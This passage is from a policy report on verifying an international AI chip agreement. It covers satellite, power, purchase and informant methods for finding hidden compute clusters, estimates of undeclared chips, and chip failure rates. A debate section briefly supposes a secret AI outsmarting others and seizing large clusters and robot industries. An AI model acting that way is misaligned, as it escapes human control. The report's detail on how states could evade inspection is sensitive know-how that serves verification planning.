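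Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites Clymer tested. If the classifier found 10 out of 10, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). If it found 30 out of 30, the rate could be as low as 90 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the classifier mistook ordinary buildings for data centers. They acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

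### What mapping known sites has shown

Epoch AI has made the largest public effort to find AI data centers from outside. Its map now covers 96 of them, which together have 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. They average about 157 megawatts, nearly 16 times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult.

Epoch AI's researchers usually look for data centers in news stories, building permits and other local documents first, then count cooling units and fans in satellite images, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they combined land-use maps, gas turbine permits and images of the cooling equipment. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites altogether, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

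Estimates of how many chips a known building holds are also imprecise. The true cooling capacity can be twice or half what Epoch AI's model gives, depending on how fast the fans run. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska site has 199,000 H100e. If that figure depended on cooling alone, the site could have about 100,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI narrows the range with regulatory filings and information about which chips were available, but an undeclared site would have no honest filings.

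The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied two sites in detail, following construction at the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates and identifying equipment at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. In images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, an analyst can look for rows of backup generators, electrical substations and clusters of large fans. None of these is a sure sign. In hot countries, for example, the substation may be indoors.

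In both cases, the images didn't always match what the companies had announced, so satellites are a good check on declarations. But the locations of both sites were already public, so the study tested how well analysts can watch a data center, not whether they can find one. It also focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without clear visual signs.

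Buying satellite images is the easy part of the search. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, one set of images covering all of Malaysia would cost about $5 million. Aircraft could take sharper pictures from better angles, but they need permission to fly over the country, and their pictures would also show only the outside of a building.

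### Electricity

A data center uses a lot of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less when people go home. If utilities shared their customers' records, inspectors could look for this pattern. Many other customers have it too, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cold stores, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

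A hidden cluster of older chips needs much more power to provide the same computing power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 13 MW for 10,000. Matching the performance of 10,000 H100s would take about 31,000 A100s, which would draw about 25 MW at the rated power of Nvidia's A100 servers. With newer hardware, Colossus 2 uses about 8.5 MW per 10,000 H100e, by Epoch AI's figures, and Google's Omaha site is on course to use 4.4 MW per 10,000 H100e by late 2028.

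Old chips are easier to find than new ones in one respect, because they use more power for the same amount of computing. As chips become more efficient, a search rule written in megawatts would let a larger cluster pass each year, so the inspectorate would have to keep lowering the figure.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. Central chillers appear on 3 percent of them, or about 180,000. Suppose 20 hidden clusters of 1,000 H100e are among buildings like these, and that a test based on satellite images flags 90 percent of the clusters, or 18. The chance that a flagged building really contains one is

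*hidden clusters flagged ÷ (hidden clusters flagged + ordinary buildings flagged)*

| Share of ordinary buildings flagged | False alarms | Hidden clusters flagged | Chance that a flagged building has a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 180 | 18 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

The figure of 180,000 is rough because it includes chillers much larger and smaller than a 1 MW site would need and leaves out factories. The test is also hypothetical, and Clymer's classifier, which missed all four of its small sites, performs far worse.

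A second kind of evidence helps if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose inspectors check the electricity records of the 1,818 buildings in the 1 percent row, and the check flags 90 percent of the hidden clusters and clears 90 percent of the ordinary buildings. That leaves 16 clusters and 180 false alarms, so about one visit in 12 would find a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling and electricity as independent signals, but that seems too optimistic here. A hospital, for example, has both big chillers and a steady electricity load because it never closes. If the electricity check cleared only half of the ordinary buildings, 900 would remain, and fewer than one visit in 50 would find a cluster.

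About 25 teams could visit all 1,818 flagged buildings in a year, spending three days at each. That's a reasonable amount of work to find 18 clusters, if the owners let them in. The same approach looks hopeless for sites of 100 H100e. Such a site would use packaged air-conditioning units, which are on 43 percent of American commercial buildings, so a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of those buildings would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

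An alarm could also lead to an attack. If there is credible evidence of a violation, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a country take "protective actions" against the suspected violator, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Under the draft, these are a last resort, and except in emergencies the country is expected to try other measures first, such as sanctions. The country has to explain its reasons publicly, and the treaty's governing council reviews the action, though people may already have been hurt or killed by then. A satellite image match that is wrong 99 times in 100 shouldn't count as credible evidence, and negotiators would do well to write that into the treaty.

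### Chips that are switched off

Analysts can detect computers in use by their cooling and electricity, but they can't detect stored chips this way, because a chip in a crate draws no power and gives off no heat. An analyst following the Federation of American Scientists' guidelines would classify a large building with loading bays but no cooling equipment as a probable warehouse. That classification would be correct even if the building stored 10,000 accelerators.

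A search that relies on heat and power would miss every stored chip. This matters more for the existing stock than for new chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory whether or not anyone plugs them in. Controlling new production would stop the hidden supply from growing, but an owner could wait until the fifth year to install chips that a first-year search had missed. The inspectorate would therefore have to keep searching for as long as the missing chips remained useful.

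A stored cluster becomes easier to find once it is switched on, but analysts then have to find it before its training run ends. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take most of a year, so monthly satellite images would give analysts several chances to notice the site. A run of 10^24 FLOP would finish in three days. Heat-sensing satellites could shorten the gap between images. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, which sells thermal images, can record activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters. SatVu says a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. These are a vendor's claims, and more frequent images wouldn't solve the problem of false alarms.

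To find chips before anyone uses them, an inspectorate has to rely on documents and people. Somebody bought the chips, paid to ship them and knows where they are.

### Purchases and money

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, points out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal undeclared sites. An order for chillers, transformers and backup generators from a company with no known data center would be worth asking about. *AML for AI*, a short proposal on an internet forum, suggests combining such clues with permits, shipping records, company ownership and job advertisements in one system, as banks do when they look for money laundering. Its author calls the idea very raw.

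Public records contain leads. Kondi's *Covert Compute*, published by C4ADS (2026), found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, as part of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

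At typical H100 prices, those shipments would amount to roughly 475 chips. Together with the universities' purchases, that's about a thousandth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Public documents are better for deciding whom to investigate than for measuring how many chips are missing. An inspectorate with access to private invoices and bank records should do much better.

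### Staff and informants

Somebody has to install the servers, repair them and pay the bills, and any of these people might talk. If *k* people know about a site and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it within a year, then

*chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

| People who know | Each has a 5% chance of reporting | Each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
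| 20 | 64% | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Rewards and legal protection are meant to raise *p*. Unlike a satellite, an informant can report a small site, or a room full of crates, as easily as a large building. But fewer people know about small sites, and colleagues who share loyalties or fears don't decide independently. In a government project staffed by vetted employees who could go to prison for reporting it, everyone's *p* might be close to zero.

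Informants also raise false alarms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large fraud cases to the people who reported them. In its 2024 financial year it received nearly 25,000 tips, more than half of them from just two people, and rewarded 47 informants. Before sending inspectors, an inspectorate could ask the informant for evidence it can check, such as a serial number or a photograph of the machines.

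Scher and Thiergart think an inspectorate could start using human sources, including interviews by international officials, in less than a year. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would also monitor where AI researchers work. Such monitoring could reveal a secret project when several specialists leave for an unknown employer. But it would also put thousands of people under surveillance because of their skills, and it would do little to find a cluster whose operators copy published methods.

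### Intelligence work and challenge inspections

Intelligence agencies can combine these traces with intercepted messages and reports from spies. They probably couldn't recognize a training run from its internet traffic, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the cluster. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be near the site, so agencies can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

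In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that US agencies track foreign computing power much as they track fissile material to support the IAEA. It argued that governments may want an AI agreement before the technology to verify one is finished, and that barely 50 people worldwide work on that technology. The recommendation seems sensible, but other countries would have little reason to trust American findings, particularly if the sanctioned project were American. An inspectorate could accept tips from any government and treat each one only as a reason to investigate.

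Nuclear inspectors already work in roughly this way. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Analysts identified the site in commercial satellite images, and the IAEA visited in February 2003. Tips can also be wrong. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors got in the following May and found an unfinished, empty tunnel complex, which settled the question better than more satellite images could have.

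The Chemical Weapons Convention makes such visits a right, through "challenge inspections". Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse. The governing council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would have been embarrassing. Baker finds that the IAEA investigates suspect sites far more often in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, where visits are politically much easier to request. A chip treaty could similarly make visits routine, for example by allowing each side a fixed number of inspections a year without having to make an accusation.

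The convention's timetable would be too slow for chips. It allows up to 108 hours between inspectors arriving in the country and entering the site. Servers are easier to move than a chemical plant, so inspectors would need to watch the exits from the start and get inside within hours.

If the number of visits is limited, purchase records and tips become much more valuable. Suppose investigators look for a suspicious purchase or a credible tip about each of the 1,818 flagged buildings, and find one for half of the hidden clusters but only one in 1,000 of the ordinary buildings. Visiting the eleven buildings with such evidence would uncover nine clusters. It would miss the other nine flagged clusters and the two that the satellite test didn't flag. Inspectors should therefore also visit some flagged buildings picked at random, which could uncover some of the remaining nine.

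For clusters below about 10,000 H100e, the case therefore looks strong for starting with documents and informants, then checking the leads against satellite images and electricity records. This approach is weakest against a government hiding its own project, because that government controls the records and can frighten the staff. A government is also the most likely owner of a hidden cluster large enough for satellites to find.

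## Estimating how much computing power could stay hidden

No search will find every undeclared chip, so an inspectorate also needs an estimate of what it has missed. Chips can be missing from its accounts because nobody traced the owner, the records name a false owner, a country understated its own production, or somebody reported working chips as scrap. The tables below give an estimate for each of these, based on the stock at the end of 2025, about 20.2 million H100e, since ownership data are most complete for that date. The estimates cover chips that remain undeclared after owners have filed their lists and inspectors have compared them with the available records, but before anyone searches buildings.

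How much computing power could stay hidden depends heavily on how governments behave. A cooperative state opens its companies' and factories' records. A reluctant one signs the agreement and files declarations but gives inspectors little help. In the worst case, a state hides chips as a matter of policy.

### Layer by layer

On paper, buyers outside China and the seven large companies that Epoch AI tracks hold about 3.36 million H100e. Subtracting the 660,000 in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate, which belong in the row for false owners, leaves 2.70 million.

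Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million of the world's 4.5 million untraced chips, or about 22 percent, without a known owner. Applying that share to the 2.70 million gives 600,000. Untraced owners may still come forward, so the table assumes that a tenth of these chips stay undeclared in the cooperative case, where dealers disclose their records, and half in the reluctant case. The high value assumes that all of them stay hidden, because a state that hides chips by policy can buy them through front companies.

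For chips under a false owner, the table applies the same three shares to the low end, median and high end of Epoch AI's smuggling range. An amnesty would bring in most of these chips if China helped, but a government with a policy of hiding chips would declare none. If smugglers moved as many as 1.6 million H100e, only 1.76 million of the 3.36 million would belong to other owners, so the high value for untraced owners must be reduced. Otherwise, the high case would count 355,000 H100e twice.

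ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese designers had sold 904,000 H100e in total, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. The low estimate of hidden computing power assumes that open factory logs leave 2.5 percent unexplained, the same share as in the American plutonium account. In the middle case, the true total is at the top of ChinaTalk's range and China hides about 200,000 H100e by declaring the central estimate, which outsiders couldn't disprove. A state set on hiding chips could declare the bottom of the range and hide 540,000.

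False scrapping mainly concerns the 15.7 million H100e owned by the seven large companies. At the failure rate in Meta's training run, about 6 percent a year, roughly 940,000 H100e would fail annually. The low value assumes that inspectors examine the remains and that 2 percent of reported failures are false. The middle value assumes 10 percent, for a country where inspectors see only paperwork. The high value assumes 30 percent, which would require organized fraud with official help. These three percentages have the least evidence behind them.

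| Hidden chips (H100e) | Cooperative | Reluctant | Hides chips by policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traced owner | 70,000 | 300,000 | 390,000 |
| False owner | 30,000 | 330,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Error in domestic production | 20,000 | 200,000 | 540,000 |
| False scrapping | 20,000 | 90,000 | 280,000 |
| **Total** | **140,000** | **920,000** | **2,810,000** |
| As a share of 20.2 million | 0.7% | 4.6% | 14% |
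| Consumer GPUs (not in the total) | 4.2 million | 10 million | 27 million |

The last column describes a world in which both the US and Chinese governments cheat, and no single government could hold everything in it. The smuggled and Chinese-made chips are in China, while the companies that could fake large numbers of scrap reports are American.

Consumer GPUs are listed separately because few people would register them, whatever governments do. The three figures are low, middle and high estimates of their total computing power. These estimates exceed those for all the hidden accelerators combined, but gaming cards are much less useful for training than the totals suggest.

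All these figures would be larger today. If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the same shares stay hidden, the three totals will be about 2.5 times as large.

### The input that matters most

The next table varies one input at a time, starting from the reluctant case and its total of 920,000.

| Input | Range tried | Total hidden (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of untraceable and smuggled chips that stay undeclared | 10% to 100% | 420,000 to 1,550,000 |
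| Chips smuggled to China | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 780,000 to 1,290,000 |
| Error in domestic production | 20,000 to 540,000 | 740,000 to 1,260,000 |
| False share of scrap reports | 2% to 30% | 850,000 to 1,110,000 |

Whether holders declare their chips affects the estimate of hidden computing power about twice as much as any other factor. Better smuggling statistics would help less than one might expect, because a smuggled chip is no longer hidden once its owner declares it, and moving a chip into the smuggled row removes it from the row for untraced owners.

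An inspectorate could start to measure how many holders stayed silent after the first declarations, which sales records can't show in advance. If server makers' lists name 1,000 small buyers, inspectors could visit 100 of them at random. Finding undeclared chips at ten would suggest that about a tenth of the buyers on the lists had stayed silent. Buyers who appear on no list are probably more secretive, so a tenth would be a minimum estimate for them.

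### Koopmanschap and Barten's million

The middle total is close to the "on the order of a million" unaccounted-for chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's paper. This agreement only weakly supports either number, since both start from the same Epoch AI ownership data.

Koopmanschap and Barten use their estimate of a million untraced chips as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cheating state might exceed it, because the estimate leaves out chips that a known owner conceals and chips that a country never reports making. For anyone else the bound is very loose, since reaching it would mean gathering every untraced chip in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they have not investigated deliberate concealment in depth and that its possible extent is very uncertain.

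### Where Plan A's 98.5 percent comes from

*Introducing Plan A* takes the 98.5 percent figure from a supplement on covert projects. A reader quotes the key estimate in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published the day after the scenario came out in July 2026. The supplement considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal. It estimates that the effort would get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. At the upper end, the two governments would know where 98.6 percent of the computing power was, so the 98.5 percent figure looks like that pessimistic estimate, rounded.

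This number is a forecast about one government's secret project, not the result of trying to trace chips. It assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently, and it doesn't cover chips that a dealer or a small company fails to declare for its own reasons. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

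The number of chips that a percentage represents also depends on the date. With a stock of 20 million H100e, 1.5 percent is 300,000, which falls between the cooperative and reluctant totals above. But Plan A's scenario has a world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, when 1.5 percent would be 3 million. The reader who quoted the supplement gives its median for the covert project as 1.5 million H100e, which would be 0.75 percent of that larger stock. A reply adds that this is before accounting for detection, presumably meaning the chance that somebody discovers the project later. In the scenario's branch with a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e.

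Past smuggling gives a rough check on the interval. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100e, was 1.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and the median was 3.3 percent. Smugglers had therefore probably taken a larger share to China than Plan A expects a covert project to acquire. Both estimates can be right if stricter enforcement stops most smuggling in the year before the deal and most Chinese companies declare the smuggled chips they have, but that is a lot to expect in one year.

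### The debate in July 2026

Plan A allows for some chips staying hidden. *Introducing Plan A* treats the missing 1.5 percent as the most either side could conceal. It reports a calculation that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The reasoning is that progress depends mainly on computing power, and the open projects would have vastly more of it.

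Several critics objected to that reasoning rather than to the count. The reader who quoted the supplement argued that 1.5 million H100e is an enormous amount in absolute terms. If simulating a human brain takes one petaFLOP per second (10^15 operations per second), as the reader assumes, such a project could simulate more than a million brains. The reader also asked what would stop it from rediscovering algorithms that the agreement had banned. Someone in the same discussion replied that Plan A lets computing power grow and holds algorithms back because algorithms spread to covert projects and computing power doesn't. This explains how the open projects stay ahead, but it doesn't address the worry that a project far behind them might still be dangerous.

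A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked whether the model allows for a sudden breakthrough, such as a brainlike design that needs much less computing power. The reply was that such leaps have rarely worked far below frontier scale, and that nothing about Plan A would make them more likely. The historical record supports this reply, but it covers few years in which anyone had a strong reason to look for methods that work on a small number of chips.

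Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the danger lies in the declared chips rather than the hidden ones. Under Plan A, companies would keep adding computing power and would publish new algorithms, including those that the participating countries then judged too dangerous to use. Forethought calls this accumulation dry tinder. If one project with many declared chips broke the rules, it could apply all the banned techniques at once and might have superintelligence within a week. Finding the last 1.5 percent of chips would not prevent this, but an inventory would show which owners had enough chips to try it.

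A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario proposed destroying many existing GPUs, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. A reply on the project's behalf said that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage while everyone else had huge open clusters, but it might take the lead after some years of better algorithms if the world had given up most of its chips.

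The reader answered that Plan A has the opposite weakness, because a secret AI that outsmarted the others could try to take over the large clusters and robot industries that Plan A leaves in place. A world with few computers and robots would offer it less to seize. Both arguments seem sound, so an inspectorate has to consider both the hidden chips and the computing power running in the open when it sets its target quantity.

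### From a hidden total to a usable cluster

If the hidden chips in the reluctant case all worked together, they could complete about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, at about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP per H100e. The largest frontier training runs at the end of 2025 used roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with decentralized runs. McGuire reports that the computing power used in a frontier run has grown an average of 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, the largest runs would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026.

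The hidden totals also look large compared with the fleets of leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 996,000 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, such as 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. The reluctant total of 920,000 would fall between the medians for Meta and SpaceXAI. The total for states that hide chips by policy is above the top of every developer's range.

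These comparisons exaggerate the threat, because the hidden chips would belong to many people who don't know or trust one another. A university with 40 undeclared A100s and a dealer with a crate of H200s add to the total without making anyone's cluster larger. The table gives a guess at how much of the hidden computing power the largest single actor could use.

| | Cooperative | Reluctant | Hides chips by policy |
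|---|---|---|---|
| Total hidden (H100e) | 140,000 | 920,000 | 2,810,000 |
| Largest usable cluster (H100e) | 14,000 | 92,000 | 500,000 |
| FLOP per year from that cluster | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 6.2 × 10^27 |

The first two cases assume that the largest holder has a tenth of the total. Hidden chips could be more concentrated than that, as they are in the alleged smuggling cases.

If the Chinese government hid chips as a matter of policy, it could in principle gather about 2.1 million H100e of smuggled and domestically made hardware, but it would have to house them at sites small enough to conceal. Ten sites of 50,000 H100e each would hold the 500,000 in the table, the same as in Plan A's scenario. Each site would draw about 65 megawatts if it used H100s, and the sites would need fast connections to work together on one model.

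A secret project would get more research out of its chips than a company does, because it has no customers to serve. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and running its products in 2025, leaving about 870,000 H100e for research. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100e would have had 57 percent of that amount. OpenAI has expanded since then and planned to spend about three times as much on computing power in 2026 as in 2025.

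Even in the cooperative case, enough computing power could stay hidden to train a model like GPT-4. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs. If these were A100s, as is widely believed, they had the computing power of 8,000 H100s. A cluster of 14,000 H100e could repeat that training in about six weeks. But the paper also cites an expectation that a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030, more than any cluster in the table has.

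For a sanctioned project that only has to stay ahead, the largest usable cluster is therefore the better measure of danger. Scattering the chips offers much less protection under a treaty that forbids runs of 10^24 FLOP, because 80 H100s can complete one in a year. The 140,000 H100e in the cooperative case could be divided into 1,750 sets of 80.

### Informants against early preparation

An optimist can argue that the dangerous part of the hidden stock is also the easiest to find. There are few chipmakers, and their records would show if a large number of chips were missing. A cluster of 100,000 chips would also involve many people who could report it. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry estimated a more than 70 percent chance that spies would uncover a covert project. That reader expected the project to be attacked once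 it was found, and so doubted that the United States or China would start one.

Another commenter replied that each government could gain power by building an AI beyond the agreed limit, even if both had set a low limit because they feared AI. Discovery could also come too late. If a project has a 30 percent chance of being discovered in any year, the chance of discovery is about two in three within three years but only 9 percent within the first three months. A high chance of eventual discovery might deter a cautious government, but a determined one could still finish its first training run.

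The pessimist expects a state to prepare before the agreement begins. Negotiations over chips would take months and would probably become public, giving everyone time to stock up. China rushed to import high-bandwidth memory before the American controls of December 2024 took full effect, and a state preparing for a treaty could do the same with finished chips and keep them in crates. It might not even need a new program, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 480,000 H100e to China in 2025 alone, almost as much as the covert project has in Plan A's scenario.

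A longer head start adds relatively few chips, because most of the stock is recent. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of the chips that exist when the agreement starts were made in the last year and 84 percent in the last two. A state that secretly takes 1 percent of new production therefore ends up with 0.6 percent of the stock if it starts one year before the agreement, and 0.84 percent if it starts two years before. The extra year is more useful for building hidden sites and training their staff than for gaining chips.

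Stockpiling 500,000 H100e would also cost nearly $14 billion, at $27,500 each, and the chips would lose value in storage as newer ones came out. A government that believed its survival depended on a secret project would probably still pay.

IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that export controls should correct past mistakes by planning further ahead and updating the rules faster. Negotiators could apply this to stockpiling by dating the opening inventory well before the talks began. Each country would have to account for every chip it held on that date or received since, including any that sellers' records showed it had bought during the negotiations. This wouldn't catch purchases through shell companies or chips from a country's own factories. To find those, the inspectorate would need factory logs and buyers' records from the same period, which a state that had planned ahead would have had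 time to falsify.

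## Whether old chips stop mattering

A government that stores accelerators for several years is betting that they will still be useful when it takes them out. Chips become less important with age because they break, their owners stop finding them worth running, and newer chips reduce their share of the world's computing power. Only breakage reduces what a hidden cluster can compute, and it is fairly slow for the first few years. An inspectorate that ignores old chips because it expects them to stop mattering tends to confuse these three processes.

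### How often chips break

Much of the evidence on how often chips fail comes from training runs, because one bad chip can stop thousands of others and operators log each interruption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, an annual failure rate of about 6 percent. Including the 72 caused by the GPUs' memory raises the rate to about 9 percent.

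*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3. If each server held eight GPUs, faults in the GPUs and their memory came to about 3 per 100 GPUs a year. Meta had fixed some specific causes of interruptions and removed malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively.

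A chip can still work after a failure interrupts a training job. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, in which restarting fixed 73 percent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Ten of these produced a GPU error code, and for all ten, Nvidia recommended first restarting the job, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

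The highest published failure rate comes from IBM, whose hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). That would be roughly 20 to 45 percent a year. But the figure seems to cover all the hardware in IBM's clusters, and vendors could repair many of the failed parts.

A few bad servers often cause much of a cluster's trouble. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studied 24,000 A100s over 11 months and found that 1.2 to 1.7 percent of the servers were "lemons" that failed repeatedly. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. The owner of a hidden cluster could therefore make it much more reliable by unplugging a small share of its servers.

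*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) compares two generations of chips on Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois. Its A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors in 9.6 million GPU-hours, or about 3 a year for every 100 GPUs. Its H100s had 24 in 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about 10 a year for every 100, probably because they have more memory. The H100s' other components failed less often than the A100s' did. The H100 data cover only 146 days, so they can't show how those chips age.

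### Seven years of Titan

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, offers a much longer record. It had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs and ran from 2012 to 2019. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that at first a GPU failed about once a week. Failures began to rise in mid-2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 GPUs a day. The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that carried the chip, not in the chip itself. Heat made the problem worse, and the cards highest in each rack failed soonest.

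Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 19,319 of Titan's older cards in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*. Of these cards, 4,220 failed and 15,099 (78 percent) had not failed when their records ended. The 78 percent is not a seven-year survival rate, because the operators removed thousands of cards before they could fail. Failures per year of service are a better measure. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* puts the total time in service at more than 100,000 GPU-years, which implies about 4 failures per 100 GPU-years, even with the defect.

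Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that failures had removed about 7 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips, or up to 27 percent on pessimistic assumptions. It assumed lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mean is a midpoint between 9 years, based on the Llama 3 run, and roughly 3, based on 2.9 years between failures on Titan. The Titan figure looks too low. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-years would have produced about 34,000 failures, eight times as many as Min and colleagues counted. They left out newer cards, but very few of those had failed. Epoch AI treats both lifespan figures as lower bounds because some of the failures weren't fatal.

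The choice of curve matters little for the first few years but enormously after that. The table applies three assumptions to a cache of 660,000 H100e, Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025.

| Years of use | Left at 3% losses a year | Left at 9% a year | Left with Epoch AI's lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 570,000 | 410,000 | 330,000 |
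| 8 | 520,000 | 310,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 490,000 | 260,000 | 300 |

We can't yet tell which column is right for modern accelerators after year five, since even the oldest A100s are only about six years old. The bell curve probably drops too steeply. The P100 went on sale in 2016, and researchers still mention it in papers from 2026, though 36 percent less often than the year before, according to Air Street Press.

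Older GPUs also fail more often, which makes a cluster harder to use before it becomes useless. After Titan's operators had replaced about half of its GPUs, Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 GPUs would run for 57 hours before one failed if all the cards were new, and 11 hours if all were old. If each failure erased half an hour of work, the job on old cards would lose less than 5 percent of its time. Interruptions are a much bigger problem for the largest jobs. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and ordinary recovery methods would leave only 44 percent of the time for training. Their own method raises that to 80 percent.

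### Storage, spares and repairs

All of these rates come from chips in use. A stored chip wears differently because it isn't hot, carries no current, and doesn't expand and contract as jobs start and stop. Heat was the main contributor in Nvidia's model of the Titan failures, so cool storage should prevent many failures of that kind. Moisture and polluted air can still corrode metal parts, and careless handling can damage connectors. There seem to be no published failure rates for stored accelerators, so an inspectorate should assume that nearly all of them will still work after five years.

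Cluster operators keep spares in case of failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers with four more in reserve, and Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job needs about 5 percent extra capacity to stay available 99.9 percent of the time. If the seven large companies in Epoch AI's ownership data kept 5 percent of their chips in reserve, that would be nearly 800,000 H100e, more than the smuggled total. Some of these spares would be on shelves, where they are easy to lose track of, so inspectors should count them too.

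Spares eventually run out, and the manufacturer may no longer sell the part. Nvidia had stopped making Titan's GPUs by the time the failures peaked, but the operators still got 9,500 replacements from old stock or special production. A secret project couldn't order a special production run, but it could take parts from its own dead servers and pay for repairs.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialized in repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and that one of them fixed up to 500 a month. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e correspond to roughly 466,000 physical chips, of which about 42,000 would fail each year at a 9 percent failure rate. Seven companies each fixing 500 a month could handle all of them, if every chip were repairable. Titan's cards are an encouraging example for repairers, because the processors were sound and the fault lay in a cheap part beside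 them. Repair shops can also help inspectors find chips, since their customers have them.

### When owners stop using them

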